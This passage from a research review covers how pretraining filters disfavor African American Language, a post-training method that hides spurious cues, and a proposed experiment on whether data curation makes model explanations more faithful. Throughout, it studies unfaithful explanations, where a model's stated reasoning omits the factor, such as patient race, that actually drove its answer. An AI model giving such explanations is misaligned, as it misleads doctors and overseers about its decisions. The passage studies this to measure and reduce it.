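- About 12% of the flagged documents shared a sequence of eight words or word fragments with hip hop lyrics.
- The annotators thought that native speakers probably hadn't written 51% of the texts with AAL features. Some came from companies imitating AAL on social media.
- They judged 24.5% of the texts to reinforce stereotypes and 28.9% to be inappropriate for a language model to produce.

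The last two figures are uncertain because the annotators barely agreed with one another. Their agreement on stereotypes was −0.021, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance.

#### Whose text the filters keep

C4's developers dropped every page that contained a word from a block list. Deas and colleagues found that the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those the classifier had flagged as African American Language. It also changed which features of the dialect remained, making sentences without a form of "to be", such as "he running", much rarer.

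The researchers also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of documents in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia. Thirteen gave higher scores to White Mainstream English and would therefore keep more of it. Most filters rated transcripts of natural conversation above lyrics and social media posts, but such transcripts are rare online, so the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

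A filter that removes ordinary conversation in AAL but leaves lyrics and advertisements can create a spurious correlation, because the dialect will then predict certain subjects in the remaining text. Deas and colleagues didn't train models on filtered and unfiltered text to compare them, so they don't show that this happens, or how strongly it would affect a model's answers.

Deleting toxic sentences reduced stereotype bias in the BabyLM study, but toxicity filters are among those found to disfavor AAL. Trhlik and colleagues didn't test how well their models understood the dialect, so their scores would not have shown a loss in that understanding.

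### Leaving the corpus alone

Some researchers try to stop a finished model from using its spurious correlations. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, do this by hiding the words that trigger them. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini finds the events in a question, such as "husbands set the alarm", and replaces them with symbols.
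2. A program assigns each symbol a random capital letter, so the event might become "A = 1".
3. The researchers fine-tune a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on these abstract questions and their worked solutions.
4. When the model gets a new question, GPT-4o-mini and the program convert it in the same way first.

Because the letters are random, they can't predict the answer, and the model has to rely on the logical structure of the question.

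Gui and Ji used two collections of yes-or-no questions. CLadder asks about cause and effect, and PrOntoQA asks whether a conclusion follows from stated rules. Each comes in three versions: one with ordinary questions, one with events swapped to contradict common sense, and one with made-up words. GPT-4o scored 85% on the ordinary PrOntoQA questions and 67% on those that contradict common sense, which suggests that it relied partly on familiar associations. On CLadder it scored about 56% on both versions, barely better than guessing, so there was no sign of this reliance.

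The table shows how fine-tuning affected Qwen2.5-3B. In every case the training included the reasoning steps.

| Test and training | Ordinary | Contradicts common sense | Made-up words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, 100 examples, original words | 99.5% | 70.8% | 79.0% |
| PrOntoQA, 100 examples, letters | 87.5% | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| PrOntoQA, 90% of the data, original words | 100.0% | 74.0% | 83.8% |
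| PrOntoQA, 90% of the data, letters | 99.5% | 93.0% | 96.8% |
| CLadder, 100 examples, original words | 68.0% | 68.9% | 62.7% |
| CLadder, 100 examples, letters | 76.0% | 78.0% | 69.4% |
| CLadder, 90% of the data, original words | 95.4% | 95.7% | 88.1% |
| CLadder, 90% of the data, letters | 93.1% | 94.6% | 88.6% |

On PrOntoQA, replacing words with letters helped greatly on questions that contradict common sense. Using far more data with the original words instead raised accuracy on these questions only from 70.8% to 74.0%. On CLadder, the letters helped with 100 examples, but the advantage disappeared with more data.

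The method can also lower accuracy on ordinary questions. Gui and Ji write that accuracy falls by no more than 3%, but with 100 PrOntoQA examples it fell by 12 percentage points. On PrOntoQA, their limit holds only for the models trained on most of the data.

GPT-4o-mini also rewrites every question, replacing names with letters, before the fine-tuned small model sees it. The small model may still have the old associations, but the letters don't trigger them. This works for logic puzzles because the names don't matter, but they do matter in a doctor's question. If "creatinine" becomes "B", the model can't use the patient's race as a shortcut, but it also can't use what it learned about kidneys.

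The paper measures only whether the final answer is right. The models wrote out their reasoning, so the same experiment could have tested whether hiding the names made that reasoning more faithful.

### Does curation improve explanations?

To find out whether curating the data improves a model's explanations, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on the original and curated versions of a pretraining corpus, then measure whether the explanations became truer or more faithful. A limited search of preprints on language models since mid-2024 turned up no such study.

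The closest result comes from Mayne and colleagues, who compared Olmo 3 at successive stages of training. After the main pretraining, Olmo's developers train the model further on a smaller selection of high-quality text. Over the period that includes this training, from the end of the main pretraining to the finished base model, the explanations became no more informative and in some cases less so. They improved only in post-training, where the largest reasoning model reached an NSG of 34.3%. NSG measures how much explanations help an observer.

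This is only weak evidence that better text does little for faithfulness. The developers chose the text to improve the models' abilities, not to remove a spurious correlation. The later checkpoints had also received more training, and no matching model had continued training on unselected text.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) also suggests that post-training affects how faithful explanations are. It measured faithfulness by altering models' internal activity, and compared pretrained models of three sizes with their chat versions. On one set of common-sense questions, the score rose from 13 for the smallest pretrained model to 25 for its chat version, from 18 to 39 for the middle size, and from 34 to 37 for the largest.

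Other researchers train models directly to explain their own answers. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) finds the word that most influenced a model's answer, such as "hate" in "I hate waking up early", and trains the model on explanations that identify it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) builds a separate training set for each model, because a detail that changes one model's answer may not affect another's. Ordinary web text can't supply such examples, since the right explanation depends on the model.

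#### An experiment that would settle it

The kidney equation would be a good subject because researchers could remove the race multiplier from the training data separately from the false claim about muscle mass that people used to justify it. The multiplier appears in formulas, tables and worked results. Researchers could prepare four versions of an open corpus, one with both the multiplier and the claim, one without the multiplier, one without the claim, and one with neither. They could then train several models on each version, with different random settings and the same post-training. They would replace the removed text with unrelated text of the same length and, as a control, train more models on a corpus in which randomly chosen passages had been replaced.

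These are plausible outcomes, not results:

| Corpus | Effect of race on the estimate | Likely explanation for a Black patient's result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier and muscle claim kept | Raises it by about 16% | "Black patients have more muscle": false, but it does reveal that race mattered |
| Only the muscle claim removed | Raises it by about 16% | "Her creatinine is normal for her age": possibly true, but unfaithful because it omits race |
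| Only the multiplier removed | None | "Black patients have more muscle": false and unfaithful |
| Both removed | None | "Her creatinine is normal for her age": possibly true and faithful |

The second row is the most worrying. A filter for false statements would remove the muscle claim but might keep a table of correct calculations from the old equation. The model would then score better on a test of truth alone, but it would still overestimate kidney function, and its explanations would no longer contain the claim that might have alerted a doctor.

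The experiment therefore needs three separate measurements:

- **The effect of race on the answers.** The researchers would change only the patient's race and fit the multiplier, as Han and colleagues did.
- **The truth of the explanations.** Several physicians would judge each one without knowing which corpus the model came from. Several are necessary because raters often disagreed about such answers in earlier studies.
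- **The faithfulness of the explanations.** The researchers would compare how much race affects the answers with how often the explanations mention it, and test whether the explanations help an observer predict the answer for a patient of another race.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) lists the last two of these tests as standard, along with editing a model's chain of thought to see whether its answer changes. All of these tests are indirect, because nobody can directly observe what influenced a decision.

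If curation removes the effect of race on the model's decisions, the model can no longer omit that effect from its explanations. The explanations will then get higher faithfulness scores even if the model is no better at describing its decisions. The researchers should therefore also ask about a correlation they left in the corpus, such as the old adjustment for lung function. If the model still left that correlation out of its explanations, curation would have corrected one answer without making the explanations more reliable in general.

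Curating the data need not be prohibitively expensive. Mayne and colleagues found that even a model with 0.6 billion parameters gave explanations that helped observers a little, though it had learned from far more text than a BabyLM. Researchers could also take an open model and retrain it only on the stretch of text they had changed, as Nadkarni and colleagues did. They would then have to give each version the same post-training, because a model that has only learned to continue text may not explain its answers at all.
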